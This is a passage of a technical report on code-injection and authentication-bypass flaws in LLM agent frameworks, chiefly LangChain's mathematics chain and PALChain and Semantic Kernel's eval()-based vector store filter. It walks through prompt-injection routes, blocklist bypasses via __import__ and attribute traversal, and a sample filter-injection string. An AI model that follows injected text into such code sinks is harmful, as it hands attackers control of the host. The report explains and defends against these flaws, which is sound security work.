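# Code-injection and authentication-bypass vulnerabilities in LLM agent frameworks

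## How agent frameworks turn text into actions on a computer

An agent framework is a software library or server that connects a large language model to tools, memory and data, and runs the steps between them. A language model only produces text. If a developer wants it to search a database or book a room, an ordinary program has to read that text and carry out the action, and a framework supplies most of that program. The best known is LangChain, an open-source project that began in 2022. The company behind it also publishes LangGraph, which links several agents into one workflow (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*). Microsoft has Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. CrewAI, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK do similar work. Hightower (2026) puts Langflow, Dify and n8n in a separate group of low-code builders, in which a user assembles an agent on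 screen.

Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in LLM agent frameworks, and attackers have exploited some of them. A code-injection flaw lets an attacker's data run as program code. This often gives the attacker remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on a machine from somewhere else. An authentication bypass lets someone use a protected function without valid credentials because the login check is faulty, skipped, switched off or missing. Programmers knew about both problems long before language models existed, and the way agent frameworks work helps explain why the problems keep appearing in them.

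### A pizza order, step by step

Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion*, part of the Semantic Kernel documentation, uses an agent that takes pizza orders as its example. The developer writes ordinary functions that fetch the menu, add a pizza to the cart and check out, and the framework lets the model call them.

1. It describes the functions to the model. Semantic Kernel writes out each function's name and parameters in JSON, a plain-text format for data. For adding a pizza, the description lists a size (small, medium or large), toppings from a fixed list, a quantity, and special instructions in free text. Outside text can enter here if somebody other than the developer wrote the descriptions.
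2. It sends the descriptions to the model along with the conversation so far. Here the customer's own words enter: a medium pizza with cheese and pepperoni, please.
3. The model produces either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. In this case it names the function for adding a pizza, with "Medium" as the size and "Cheese" and "Pepperoni" as the toppings.
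4. The framework reads the tool call and converts the arguments into program values. They arrive as text, and Semantic Kernel turns "Medium" into a value of a type that has only three possible members. At this point text that the model wrote, under the influence of everything it has read, enters the program.
5. The framework runs the function with those values, and the pizza goes into the cart.
6. It adds the function's result to the conversation and returns to step 2, until the model gives an ordinary reply or the framework reaches its limit on rounds. Outside text enters again, because a result may contain whatever was in the database, file or web page that the function read.

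LangChain divides the work the same way. In an example from its documentation, when a user asks about 2 times 3, the model requests a function named "multiply" with the arguments 2 and 3, and a separate executor does the multiplication. The model never acts on the machine directly. Its requests are carried out by ordinary code, which runs with whatever permissions the agent's process has and contains the flaws described in this report.

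LangChain's current developer guide, *Tools*, shows that a developer can turn a Python function into a tool that the model can call by adding a single marker line above it. The function's name and explanatory comment serve as the tool's description. Semantic Kernel uses a similar marker, and functions without it are not exposed to the model.

An attacker could do much more with some of the arguments in step 4 than with others. The size is nearly harmless because only three values can get through the conversion. The special instructions can be any text, and the model can copy a customer's sentence into that field almost word for word. Microsoft advises developers to avoid free-text parameters where they can to improve accuracy, and doing so also limits what a hostile customer can send. The program takes the customer's cart number from the user's session without passing it through the model,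 so a customer can't switch to someone else's cart by changing the wording of an order.

The developer often doesn't fully control step 1. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other programs. An agent connected to an MCP server gets both the tool descriptions and the tool results from that server, so whoever runs the server writes part of the model's input.

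### The route through the model

One way to attack such a system is to pass text through the model to a sink, the point in a program where untrusted data does damage. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, which is placing text in a model's input that makes it follow their instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the user may never see it. The model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data.

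The injected text harms the computer only when some code mishandles the resulting tool call. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic types of web vulnerability and finds that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to components that trust its output, such as a database or a command shell, rather than creating the weakness itself.

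In Python, the language of most of these frameworks, the simplest sinks are eval() and exec(), which run a string as program code. eval() computes a single expression, so eval("2 * 3") gives 6, while exec() runs whole statements. Their convenience can tempt developers to use them unsafely. As late as November 2026, LangChain's guide to tools included a calculator that consists of a single call to eval() on an expression written by the model. The calculator handles arithmetic, but it will also run any other Python expression it receives, including ones that do far more than arithmetic.

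Sinks can also appear in code that looks like ordinary data handling. A vector store is a database that represents each record as a list of numbers so that it can find records with similar meanings. Developers often add an exact filter on a field such as city or date. Microsoft's security researchers built a hotel finder with such a filter. The request "Find hotels in Paris" leads the model to call a search function with Paris as the city, and the filter narrows the records before the similarity search. In the versions they tested, the Semantic Kernel framework built this filter by pasting the city into a line of Python and running it with eval().

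Serialization is another such place. It turns program objects into text or bytes that can be stored, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from them. Frameworks do this constantly to save conversations and pass messages. Step 4 of the pizza order is a mild case, because the program has fixed in advance that the text must become a size and some toppings. Deserialization becomes dangerous when the stored text names the kind of object to rebuild, because whoever wrote the text can then influence which code runs.

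An attack along this route can fail because the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small web application called TicketOracle and tried to make its agent send web requests of the attacker's choosing, in five scenarios with seven different models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. Using a more resistant model lowers the odds that each attempt succeeds, but it doesn't fix the faulty code, and the attacker can rephrase. Microsoft's researchers say developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as if the attacker had written it.

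### The route through the server

The other way to attack a framework doesn't require deceiving a model. Several frameworks include a server that lets people build agents in a browser or lets other programs start them over a network. Each address on the server is tied to a function, such as listing, running or changing agents. If the server doesn't check who is making a request, anyone who can reach it over the network can use those functions. Langflow has the longest history of this problem, with people repeatedly executing code without logging in.

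A server should make two checks before acting on a request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, for instance by a password or a secret key. Authorization then determines what that person may do. For example, after a pizza-ordering server authenticates Alice, it still needs authorization to stop her from emptying Bob's cart.

A missing login matters more on an agent server than on most others, because running code is often part of the server's purpose. An agent builder, for example, may let users write and test small Python components. Without a login check, that feature gives RCE to anyone who can reach the server over the network, and the attacker doesn't need to break out of a quoted string to get it. These attacks are also more dependable than prompt injection, because a server with no login behaves the same way every time. Attackers can also scan the internet for more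 such servers.

One attack can combine the two routes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a forged request, sent from a logged-in user's browser, that writes false text into an agent's stored memory. The model doesn't read this text until the agent later retrieves the memory, and the text then affects the model like any other injected prompt.

### How to read a vulnerability record

Most of the flaws in the coming sections have a public record under a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-68664. The letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the middle part is a year, and the last part is a serial number. The year may differ from the one in which the flaw was found. Each entry gives a short description, the affected product and versions, and links to further information. Anyone running the software can check the affected versions first to see whether an upgrade is due.

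The record usually also gives a CWE type, from a catalogue of common programming weaknesses. CWE-94 is code injection, and CWE-306 is missing authentication for a critical function. CVE-2025-68664, a LangChain flaw that Tokarev describes in *LangDrained* (2026), has the type CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. The type identifies the programming error but generally not how an attacker reaches it, so CWE-502 would fit both a flaw reached by prompt injection and one that needs an uploaded file. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub security advisories, likewise finds that the advisories give a limited picture of how flaws appear in systems built on language models.

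The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical; CVE-2025-68664 has a score of 9.3. The main inputs are whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether it needs an account or some action by a victim, and how badly it damages secrecy, integrity and availability. Different organisations sometimes score the same flaw differently. The base score does not measure how likely an attack is or account for how a particular company has set up its servers.

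The US agency CISA keeps the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities it knows have been used against real targets. Each listing gives US federal civilian agencies a deadline for dealing with the flaw. A flaw's absence from the catalog is less conclusive, because many break-ins go unnoticed or unreported.

### Flaws in a framework and mistakes in an application

In the pizza example, Microsoft wrote the code that reads tool calls and converts arguments, and the pizza company wrote the function that fills the cart. A bug in how that function handles special instructions affects only the pizza company, whose programmers can fix it, but a bug in the conversion code is present in every application built on that version of Semantic Kernel, even if the application's own code is sound. Microsoft's researchers, who compare frameworks to an operating system for agents, therefore call the risk from a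 single such flaw systemic.

An application that contains a flaw is open to attack only if it uses the faulty feature and outside text or an outside request can reach that feature. The Semantic Kernel filter flaw, for example, endangered only agents that used a particular kind of vector store for search.

The repair also differs, because the framework's maintainers publish a corrected version and each application's owner then has to install it. Owners can do this only if they know their application uses the framework, and Tokarev points out that LangChain often enters a product as a dependency of another library, without anyone on the team having chosen it. It can also be hard to separate a flaw in the framework from one in the application. A developer who copies the calculator from LangChain's guide puts eval() into their own application, and updating LangChain will not remove it.

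### How widely developers use the frameworks

The reach of a framework flaw depends on how many applications contain the framework. Nobody knows that number, so people usually use downloads as a substitute. In October 2025, LangChain said that LangChain and LangGraph together had 90 million downloads a month and that 35 percent of the Fortune 500 used its services. The investment newsletter *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives a figure of 350 million a month for November 2026, nearly four times as many if both figures cover the same packages.

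These counts overstate the number of users. Hightower warns that they include automated traffic, such as test systems that download a library again on every run. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, reports that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, LangChain's paid platform. This isn't a count of LangChain's users either, because LangSmith works with any framework and people can use the open-source libraries without a LangSmith account.

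The download numbers for the other frameworks are smaller and rougher. AgentScout's *AI Agent Framework Ecosystem Consolidation* (2026) lists 41.1 million monthly downloads for LangGraph, 5.77 million for CrewAI and 404,000 for AutoGen. Keenable's *Developers star Dify, but measured usage runs through LangGraph* gives 34.5 million for LangGraph in mid-2026, and its shares imply about 850,000 for AutoGen, twice AgentScout's count. The ranking by GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, is different. AutoGen has about 56,000 stars, twice as many as LangGraph, and Semantic Kernel has over 27,000. AutoGen is in maintenance, and Microsoft sends new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, but developers and their machines still download AutoGen hundreds of thousands of times a month on either count.

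## LangChain in 2023: running code that the model wrote

Early versions of LangChain came with ready-made components called chains, which sent a user's request to a model and then acted on the reply. Two of these chains answered mathematics questions by asking the model for a Python program and running it on the machine that hosted the application. They were designed this way because language models of the time often got arithmetic wrong but could write a short program that got it right. This design also gave anyone who could submit a question a way to run code on the server.

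### The mathematics chain

The earlier case is LLMMathChain. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, by NVIDIA's red team, explains it with a harmless question, "What is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers?"

1. The user types the question into the application.
2. The chain pastes the question into a prompt template, a fixed text that tells the model to turn mathematical problems into Python.
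3. The model replies with a few lines of Python that generate the six numbers and add them up.
4. The chain passes those lines to exec().
5. The chain collects the program's output (20, if the series starts 1, 1) and returns it to the user as the answer.

Reduced to its essentials, the faulty pattern is two lines long:

```python
program = model.write_python(question)
exec(program)
```

The program in step 4 ran with all the rights of the application, so it could read the application's files and keys and open network connections, none of which arithmetic requires. Nothing between steps 3 and 4 checked that the program was mathematical. The developers relied on the template for that, and a user could override it by prompt injection. NVIDIA's team replaced the question with an instruction to repeat some code. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, repeated the code, and the chain ran it, displaying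 the contents of a file. The attack used the chain's intended behavior and did not depend on a parsing or escaping bug.

A third party reported the problem publicly on GitHub on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain had not dealt with it by the end of March, so NVIDIA requested a CVE identifier. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 9.8.

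In the public discussion, people suggested running the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. According to a later GitHub issue, LangChain decided against this because of "environmental issues". It replaced exec() with numexpr.evaluate(), a function from a library for numerical expressions. This was a sensible fix for a calculator, which doesn't need access to files or the network, and a more limited language gives an attacker fewer operations to exploit.

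Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* traces a second flaw to numexpr's evaluate function, which passed its input to eval() without checking it. The maintainers then made numexpr reject expressions containing characters such as semicolons and double underscores. In October 2023 LangChain added another chain, for algebra, with a similar defect. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026), it passed text to a function in the SymPy mathematics library that also uses eval(). In both cases the eval() call was in a third-party library, so searching LangChain's own code for eval() would have missed it.

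### PALChain and a list of four names

PALChain applied the same idea to word problems. Its name comes from program-aided language models, a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning as a program. Suppose a user asks how many pencils Alice has left if she buys 3 boxes of 4 and gives away 2. The model might write:

```python
def solution():
    pencils = 3 * 4
    given_away = 2
    return pencils - given_away
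```

PALChain ran this text with exec(), called the function and returned 10. As in the mathematics chain, a user who could get the model to write a different program could choose what the server ran. Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* dates the discovery to June 2023 and gives a score of 9.8.

PALChain was supposed to run whole programs, so LangChain couldn't swap in a calculator this time and inspected the programs instead. Before running a program, PALChain converted it into a syntax tree, an outline that lists each import and function call as a separate item. Palo Alto Networks, whose research group Unit 42 studied the check, describes two settings. With imports forbidden, PALChain rejected any program containing an import statement, which is how Python code normally loads extra modules. With command execution forbidden, it rejected calls to system, exec, execfile and eval. The pencil program passes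 this inspection, but a program containing eval("2 * 3") fails even though that call would only produce 6.

This is a blocklist, so it blocks only what it lists. Python's built-in function \_\_import\_\_() loads a module when given its name as a string. Calling it is not an import statement, and its name was not among the four. Unit 42 used it to load a module that starts other programs, which gave them RCE with both protections switched on. They told LangChain on 1 September 2023. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later lengthened the list. OSV's *GHSA-gjjr-63x4-v8cq* (2023) records the flaw as CVE-2023-44467, a bypass of the earlier fix, again with a score of 9.8.

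The longer list also failed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* describes CVE-2024-27444, also scored 9.8, in which an attacker reaches forbidden functions through any of eight special attributes that the check still allowed. Every Python value, even the number 3, links to its type, and from there a program can reach much of the software already loaded in memory. Code can therefore reach forbidden functions without writing their names, so a list of those names does little to stop it. Semantic Kernel's developers later tried a blocklist on Python expressions, and researchers bypassed that too.

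The affected versions, with the dates on which the flaws became public, are as follows:

| Flaw | Where it was | Published | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | Mathematics chain | 5 April 2023 | LangChain through 0.0.131 in INCIBE's record; NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 as repaired |
| CVE-2023-36258 | PALChain | 3 July 2023 | LangChain before 0.0.236, or before 0.0.247 |
| CVE-2023-39631 | numexpr, used by the mathematics chain | 1 September 2023 | LangChain before 0.0.308; numexpr before 2.8.5 |
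| CVE-2023-44467 | PALChain's first blocklist | 9 October 2023 | LangChain before 0.0.306 |
| CVE-2024-27444 | PALChain's longer blocklist | 26 February 2024 | langchain-experimental before 0.0.52 |

Sources disagree about which LangChain version fixes CVE-2023-36258, which matters to anyone checking an old installation. Wiz treats 0.0.236 as safe, while GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-2qmj-7962-cjq8* (2023), lists only 0.0.247 as safe. According to Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python software, LangChain removed PALChain from its main package in 0.0.247. Given how the checks fared, the later version is the better guide. The number of identifiers also overstates the number of flaws, because the same PALChain problem received several, including the one in GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023).

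### A package for dangerous components

By the summer of 2023, LangChain had a growing list of critical flaws in components that many of its users never used. In a public discussion that July, LangChain proposed moving every chain and agent that ran arbitrary Python or SQL into a new package, langchain-experimental. It released the first version on 22 July and gave users about a week before removing the old copies. LangChain (2023) announced the change on 31 July in "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain\_experimental".

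The move was an improvement for developers who used LangChain only to search documents, since the risky code was no longer on their machines. It did not help anyone who wanted PALChain. LangChain promised "zero changes to functionality" in the components it moved, and both of the blocklist bypasses came after the move. Some users kept using the code from its new location. One, who was building an agent for SQL databases, found that a chain was missing from the main package and asked in the discussion how to get it back.

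In the message accompanying *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, LangChain calls sandboxing Python "a very hard problem" and argues that it must be done outside the Python process, which makes it the responsibility of whoever deploys the software. In the notice it added to PALChain, LangChain warns that the class's guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and tells developers not to use the class on untrusted input. The databases then gave a bypass of those guardrails 9.8 out of 10, on the assumption that a stranger's text can reach the chain, as it can in an application that takes questions from the public.

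A later LangChain change, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, required developers to set allow\_dangerous\_code to True before such components would run. The generated code is just as dangerous as before, but developers can no longer switch the feature on without noticing, and a colleague reviewing the application can search for the setting.

LangChain is retiring the package in 2026. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, lists the package's repository as archived and no longer maintained, with the last change on 22 May 2026. The package still had about 2.5 million downloads in the month to mid-June, and 51 other packages depended on it. Many of those downloads may be automated, but the remaining users will probably not get a fix if somebody finds another way past PALChain's list.

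The mathematics chain is still available in a different package, langchain-classic, which will receive security maintenance only until December 2026, according to LangChain's *Chains*. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* marks the chain as deprecated and offers a calculator tool as a replacement. When the model is asked to divide 551,368 by 82, it sends just that expression to the tool, which evaluates it with numexpr, without access to the program's global variables, and returns 6,724. This tool is a much better example to copy than the eval() calculator in LangChain's current guide to tools, which repeats the mistake of early 2023.

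### The same flaw in other software

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to a user's own data, answered questions about tables by running Python that the model wrote for the pandas data library (CVE-2023-39662). LlamaIndex then restricted what the code could do, but researchers bypassed the restriction (CVE-2024-3098), much as they had with PALChain. Vanna.AI, which turns questions into database queries, also had the model write code to chart the results, and ran that code by default (CVE-2024-5565). A user who asked for sales by month would have seen a graph and had little reason to suspect that the server had run model-written code to draw it.

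The pattern continued after 2023. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined published flaws in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 that an attacker can exploit only through a model. In the largest group, 20 of the 41, the software executes code or an expression that the model generated. One example is a 2025 flaw in Langroid, another agent framework, whose document-chat agent passed a model-written expression to the pandas evaluator. The LLMSmith study had already searched for such flaws across several frameworks.

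### Where the code should run

The usual advice for code injection is to stop treating data as code. This works for the mathematics chain, because arithmetic doesn't need a programming language. It is harder to apply to PALChain and the table and chart features, because users want them to run programs, and PALChain can't do this without exec(). For these features, the useful decisions are where the program runs and what it is allowed to access.

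PALChain ran its programs inside the application's process, with some limits on the variables they could see and, in later versions, a default time limit of ten seconds. The time limit stops endless loops, but a program can still read a password file within ten seconds. A program that runs in the application's process has the application's rights, and the only protection against misuse of those rights is the kind of inspection that failed repeatedly.

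Isolation runs the program in a separate environment. The application can start a container or a virtual machine with its own files, no network connection and no passwords, run the pencil program there, read back the 10 and delete the environment. The developer no longer has to predict every trick in Python. A hostile program can still run freely inside the sandbox, but there is little there to steal, and an attacker would need a second flaw, in the sandbox itself, to reach the server.

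People install LangChain on laptops, in notebooks and on rented servers, and many of those places have no container software or don't permit it. That is a fair reason to leave sandboxing to the person who deploys the application, but it also means that a developer who skips the security notice gets no sandbox. Starting a fresh sandbox also takes time, which is hard to justify for simple arithmetic, and somebody has to keep it patched and install the right libraries.

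A larger problem is that useful programs need data. If a manager asks for an analysis of last year's sales, the application has to copy the sales records into the sandbox, where a hostile program can read them. If the analysis also needs internet access, the program can send the records elsewhere. The sandbox protects what stays outside it, so the developer still has to decide what goes in. In its notice, LangChain therefore asks for narrowly limited credentials as well as a sandbox.

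NVIDIA's team proposed a stricter rule in 2023 that each action should carry only the lowest level of privilege held by anyone whose text has entered the prompt. If an administrator asks an agent to summarise a stranger's web page, the agent should then act with the stranger's rights, which are almost none. The rule would have made the attacks on both chains far less damaging. It would also prevent much of what people want from agents, such as reading a customer's email and then updating the customer's account.

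Developers have meanwhile built coding agents that routinely run commands written by a model, usually on the programmer's own computer. Many of these agents ask the user to approve dangerous commands. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eight such agents and ran arbitrary commands through five of them without the user's approval.

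## Semantic Kernel: a vector store filter executed as code

To compare one city name with another in a hotel search, Semantic Kernel composed a line of Python and passed it to eval(). This comparison did not require generated code, unlike the tasks of LangChain's mathematics chain and PALChain, which were built to run Python written by a model. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft, which makes Semantic Kernel, showed that an attacker could use a single prompt to exploit that line and start a program on the host machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affects the Python edition of Semantic Kernel before version 1.39.4.

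### From a city name to a line of code

The researchers' hotel finder keeps its records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which holds them in the program's own memory instead of an outside database. The developer gives the model a search function with a parameter for the city. A request for hotels in Paris then takes five steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with "Paris" as the city.
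2. Semantic Kernel pastes that word into a template, which produces the text `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. A lambda is a small Python function without a name. This one takes a record, x, and returns True if the record's city is Paris.
3. The framework checks the text and passes it to eval(), which turns it into a working function.
4. The store calls the function once for each hotel and keeps the hotels for which it returns True.
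5. The store ranks the remaining hotels by how closely they match the meaning of the request.

Without the checks, steps 2 to 4 come down to three lines:

```python
text = f"lambda x: x.city == '{city}'"
keep = eval(text)
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if keep(hotel)]
```

Only the pair of quotation marks in the first line separates the city, which is data, from the code around it, and a city can contain quotation marks of its own. Three harmless values show the problem:

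| City supplied | Filter text after `lambda x:` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Paris` | `x.city == 'Paris'` | The hotels in Paris |
| `L'Aquila` | `x.city == 'L'Aquila'` | A syntax error and no hotels |
| `Paris' or 'a' == 'a` | `x.city == 'Paris' or 'a' == 'a'` | Every hotel |

The apostrophe in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, ends the quotation early and leaves a stray word that Python can't parse, so an honest customer could have run into this bug. The last value also ends the quotation early but continues with valid Python. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the function returns True for every record.

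Listing every hotel is harmless, but if an application relied on the filter to keep customers' documents separate, the same value could show one customer another's documents. An attacker can also put a different Python expression in place of the comparison of 'a' with 'a', and the store will run it when it calls the function on a record. Microsoft's researchers used this to open the Windows calculator, a common way to show that an attacker could have started any other program.

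Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) introduced lambda filters in June 2025, with version 1.34, to make developers' work easier. Until then, a developer who wanted articles about AI called a function named `equal_to` with two arguments, "category" and "AI". Because the value was a separate argument, an apostrophe in it had no special meaning at that point. With a lambda, the developer could write the condition as ordinary Python, and a code editor could catch mistakes in it. But when a model supplies the value while the program is running, no editor is involved, and the framework has to compose the lambda itself.

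The .NET edition of Semantic Kernel, for languages such as C#, avoids this particular problem. Developers write its filters as LINQ expressions, a query notation built into those languages, and a program can pass these expressions around as structured objects without turning them into text.

### Why the existing checks failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had expected hostile filters. Before calling eval(), the framework parsed the text into a syntax tree, as PALChain did. It accepted only lambda expressions, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It rejected text containing any name on a blocklist, such as eval, exec, open or \_\_import\_\_. It then ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed, so a filter that passed these checks could not call open() directly to read a file.

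Requiring the filter to be a lambda did not protect the hotel finder, because Semantic Kernel writes the lambda itself and puts the attacker's text inside it. A lambda's body can be any expression, including one that calls functions. The check stopped people from submitting whole programs, but a single expression is enough to start another program.

The list of forbidden names omitted four that Microsoft's researchers used, including the method that loads a module and the one that runs a shell command. The researchers also noticed that the check looked at plain names and names after a dot, but ignored anything in square brackets. Brackets in Python look up an entry in a container, and Python keeps many functions in dictionaries indexed by name. Code can therefore retrieve these functions by putting their names in brackets, where this kind of check treats a forbidden name as ordinary text.

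Removing the built-in functions only prevented the filter from calling them by name. It could no longer call `open` directly, for example, but the function was still in memory, along with everything else the application had loaded. The researchers followed the links between values and types, as in the later attack on PALChain, until they reached a component that loads modules. None of those steps needs a built-in function.

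Blocklists work badly in Python because its programs can inspect themselves in many ways. Types link to one another, and functions carry references to the modules that define them. The number of routes around a blocklist also depends on what the application has imported, so a list that is complete for a small test program may be incomplete for a large one. A new release of Python, or of any imported library, can add a route after the developers have finished their list.

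JavaScript has similar difficulties. The workflow builder n8n evaluates users' expressions on its server, behind a filter that blocks dangerous names, parses each expression and rewrites anything suspicious before it runs. Pillar Security's *n8n sandbox escape* calls the filter "quite sophisticated", but Pillar's researchers escaped from it too.

### The repair

Semantic Kernel still runs filters with eval(), but from version 1.39.4 a filter has to get through four layers of checks first:

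1. The syntax may include only safe constructs, such as comparisons, boolean logic ("and", "or"), arithmetic and literal values like 'Paris' or 3.
2. A filter may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
3. It may not use attributes that lead from a value to its type and onward to other types.
4. The only name that may stand by itself is the lambda's own parameter, x in the hotel example.

The Paris filter passes because it compares an attribute of x with a literal. Any filter that mentions os, Python's module for operating-system functions, fails at the fourth layer.

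Layers 1, 2 and 4 are allowlists. If a filter uses a Python feature that the developers never considered, an allowlist rejects it, and when the user complains, the developers can decide whether the feature is safe enough to add. A blocklist lets the same feature through, and nobody complains because nothing appears to be wrong. An allowlist can also contain mistakes, since a function on it may turn out to be dangerous, but the developers only have to examine a short list of permitted things instead of all of Python.

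The third layer is still a blocklist. Filters have to read attributes such as x.city, but every Python value also has attributes that lead to its type. A stricter rule would permit only the fields the developer declared for the record, such as a hotel's name, city and price. If the blocklist omits a dangerous attribute, the other layers limit the damage, because an attacker who found it would still have few functions to call.

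None of the four layers stops the value that returns every hotel. It consists of a comparison, the word "or" and some literals, and the allowlist permits all of them. Stopping it requires a change to the pasting. Microsoft (2025) published the code that builds these filters in June 2025 and has since changed it to insert the value with repr(), a Python function that writes a value out as a properly quoted literal:

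```python
text = f"lambda x: x.city == {repr(city)}"
```

L'Aquila now appears in double quotation marks, so its apostrophe is harmless and the search works. The always-true value becomes a single quoted string, so the store searches for hotels in a city with that name and finds none.

For the hotel finder, there is an even simpler repair that needs no eval():

```python
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]
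```

The city never becomes part of a program here, so its contents can't run as code. Semantic Kernel can't use this approach everywhere, because it also accepts complete filters as text and must evaluate them. One alternative is the guarded evaluator in IPython, an interactive Python shell. It works through the syntax tree and evaluates the parts itself under a chosen policy, and it uses the standard eval() only when the policy is set to "dangerous".

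Microsoft seems to have added the four layers in stages. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists an improvement to the in-memory filter just before version 1.39.1. For version 1.39.2, it lists a change that "inversed the filter logic", which was probably the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. Version 1.39.3 didn't change the filter but, according to NewReleases, added restrictions elsewhere, such as a list of web domains that an agent may contact. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, which examines the code, explains that the patch in 1.39.4 added the list of forbidden attributes. If that reading is right, the allowlist in 1.39.2 still allowed access to dangerous attributes, and anyone who stopped upgrading there remains exposed. Microsoft (2026) refined the filter again on 12 March, a day before preparing version 1.41.0, so a newer release is a better choice than the minimum safe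 version.

### Which applications were exposed

Microsoft gives two conditions for the attack on the hotel finder. The attacker must be able to influence the agent's input through prompt injection, and the agent must use the search plugin with an in-memory vector store in its default configuration.

The second condition is narrow. An application avoids this code if its developer replaces the default function that builds filters. The default function also skips the standard parameters, such as the query text and the number of results, so it inserts nothing into the lambda when an agent takes only a free-text query. The risk arises when the developer adds a parameter such as the city, an obvious addition to a hotel search.

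An attacker doesn't always need to go through a model to exploit the flaw. Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), the flaw's entry in the company's security update guide, describes an application that accepts filter text from users over a network, so an attacker can send it a hostile filter directly. Quoting the value with repr() would not help such an application, because the entire filter comes from the user. The four layers are its only protection.

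GitHub's security advisory, *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026), lists every version before 1.39.4 as affected. That range may be too wide, because Microsoft announced the lambda filters only with version 1.34, but upgrading older installations is still sensible. Owners who can't upgrade should avoid using the in-memory store in production.

### Severity, dates and evidence of attacks

MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the CVE record that GitHub issued, gives the vulnerability the maximum CVSS score of 10, while Microsoft gives it 9.9. Both rate the individual factors identically. The attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs a low-privilege account and requires no action by a victim. The CVSS formula yields 9.9 for those ratings and would yield 10 if the attacker needed no account, so the score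 in the CVE record looks like an error.

Microsoft's update guide is inconsistent about whether an attacker needs an account. In one answer, Microsoft says the attacker must be authenticated, and in another, that the attacker can run code "without needing to sign in". Semantic Kernel is a library with no login page, so the requirement depends on the application built with it. A hotel finder on a public website may accept requests from anyone, while a company's internal assistant may require an employee account.

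Microsoft also rates the flaw "Important", one step below the top of its severity scale, and considers exploitation unlikely. The flaw can still score 9.9 because the base score doesn't account for the likelihood of an attack. An in-memory store with the default filter and an extra search parameter is a fairly specific setup, and an outside attacker can't easily tell which agents have it.

No confirmed attack is on record. CISA's assessment of 20 February 2026, included in the CVE record, lists no exploitation, and Microsoft listed none in March. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, an AI-generated summary from later in the year, also lists no confirmed attacks and no entry in the KEV catalog. It cites a public demonstration that runs code through version 1.39.0, so attackers no longer have to work out the technique themselves.

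Upgrading doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft advises owners to determine when they were running a vulnerable version and to search that period for unusual behavior by the agent's process, such as starting a command shell or making unexpected outside connections. If they find any, they should treat the whole machine as compromised and replace the passwords and keys the agent could reach.

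Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.39.4, released on 10 February 2026 according to Wiz. The advisory followed on 19 February, and Microsoft added the flaw to its update guide on 10 March. The research post about the hotel finder appeared on 7 May, 86 days after the fix, along with an account of CVE-2026-25592, a separate file-transfer flaw in Semantic Kernel. Some reports merge the discovery, the fix and the post into one event.

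### What the documentation warned about

Microsoft's documentation warned that "filters should not be set by untrusted sources, including by LLM inputs." *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK Could Let Attackers Hijack Enterprise*, an Intelligibberish blog post of 22 February 2026, quotes this warning and calls it "clearly insufficient". The post came out three days after the advisory, so the quotation doesn't establish that the warning was there before the fix.

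Developers could also have missed it. Microsoft's guide to this store, *Using the In-Memory connector (Preview)*, states several times that the feature is in preview and may change, but doesn't mention untrusted filters. It recommends the store for prototypes and for "high-speed in-memory operations". A developer could easily take the second recommendation as approval for production use, which the advisory later advised against.

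Even a developer who read the warning carefully would have had trouble acting on it. In the hotel finder, the developer only declares a city parameter, and Semantic Kernel's default function builds the filter from whatever the model supplies. To obey the warning, the developer would have had to know how that function worked and replace it. A warning is a reasonable safeguard when developers choose to use a feature in a risky way, but here the risky use was the framework's default.

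The filter text also includes the field name. In the hotel finder, the developer fixes it as "city", so an attacker can't change it. In LangGraph, the field name was vulnerable because some of the database code pasted in filter keys that could come from outside.

### Running code by loading a saved index

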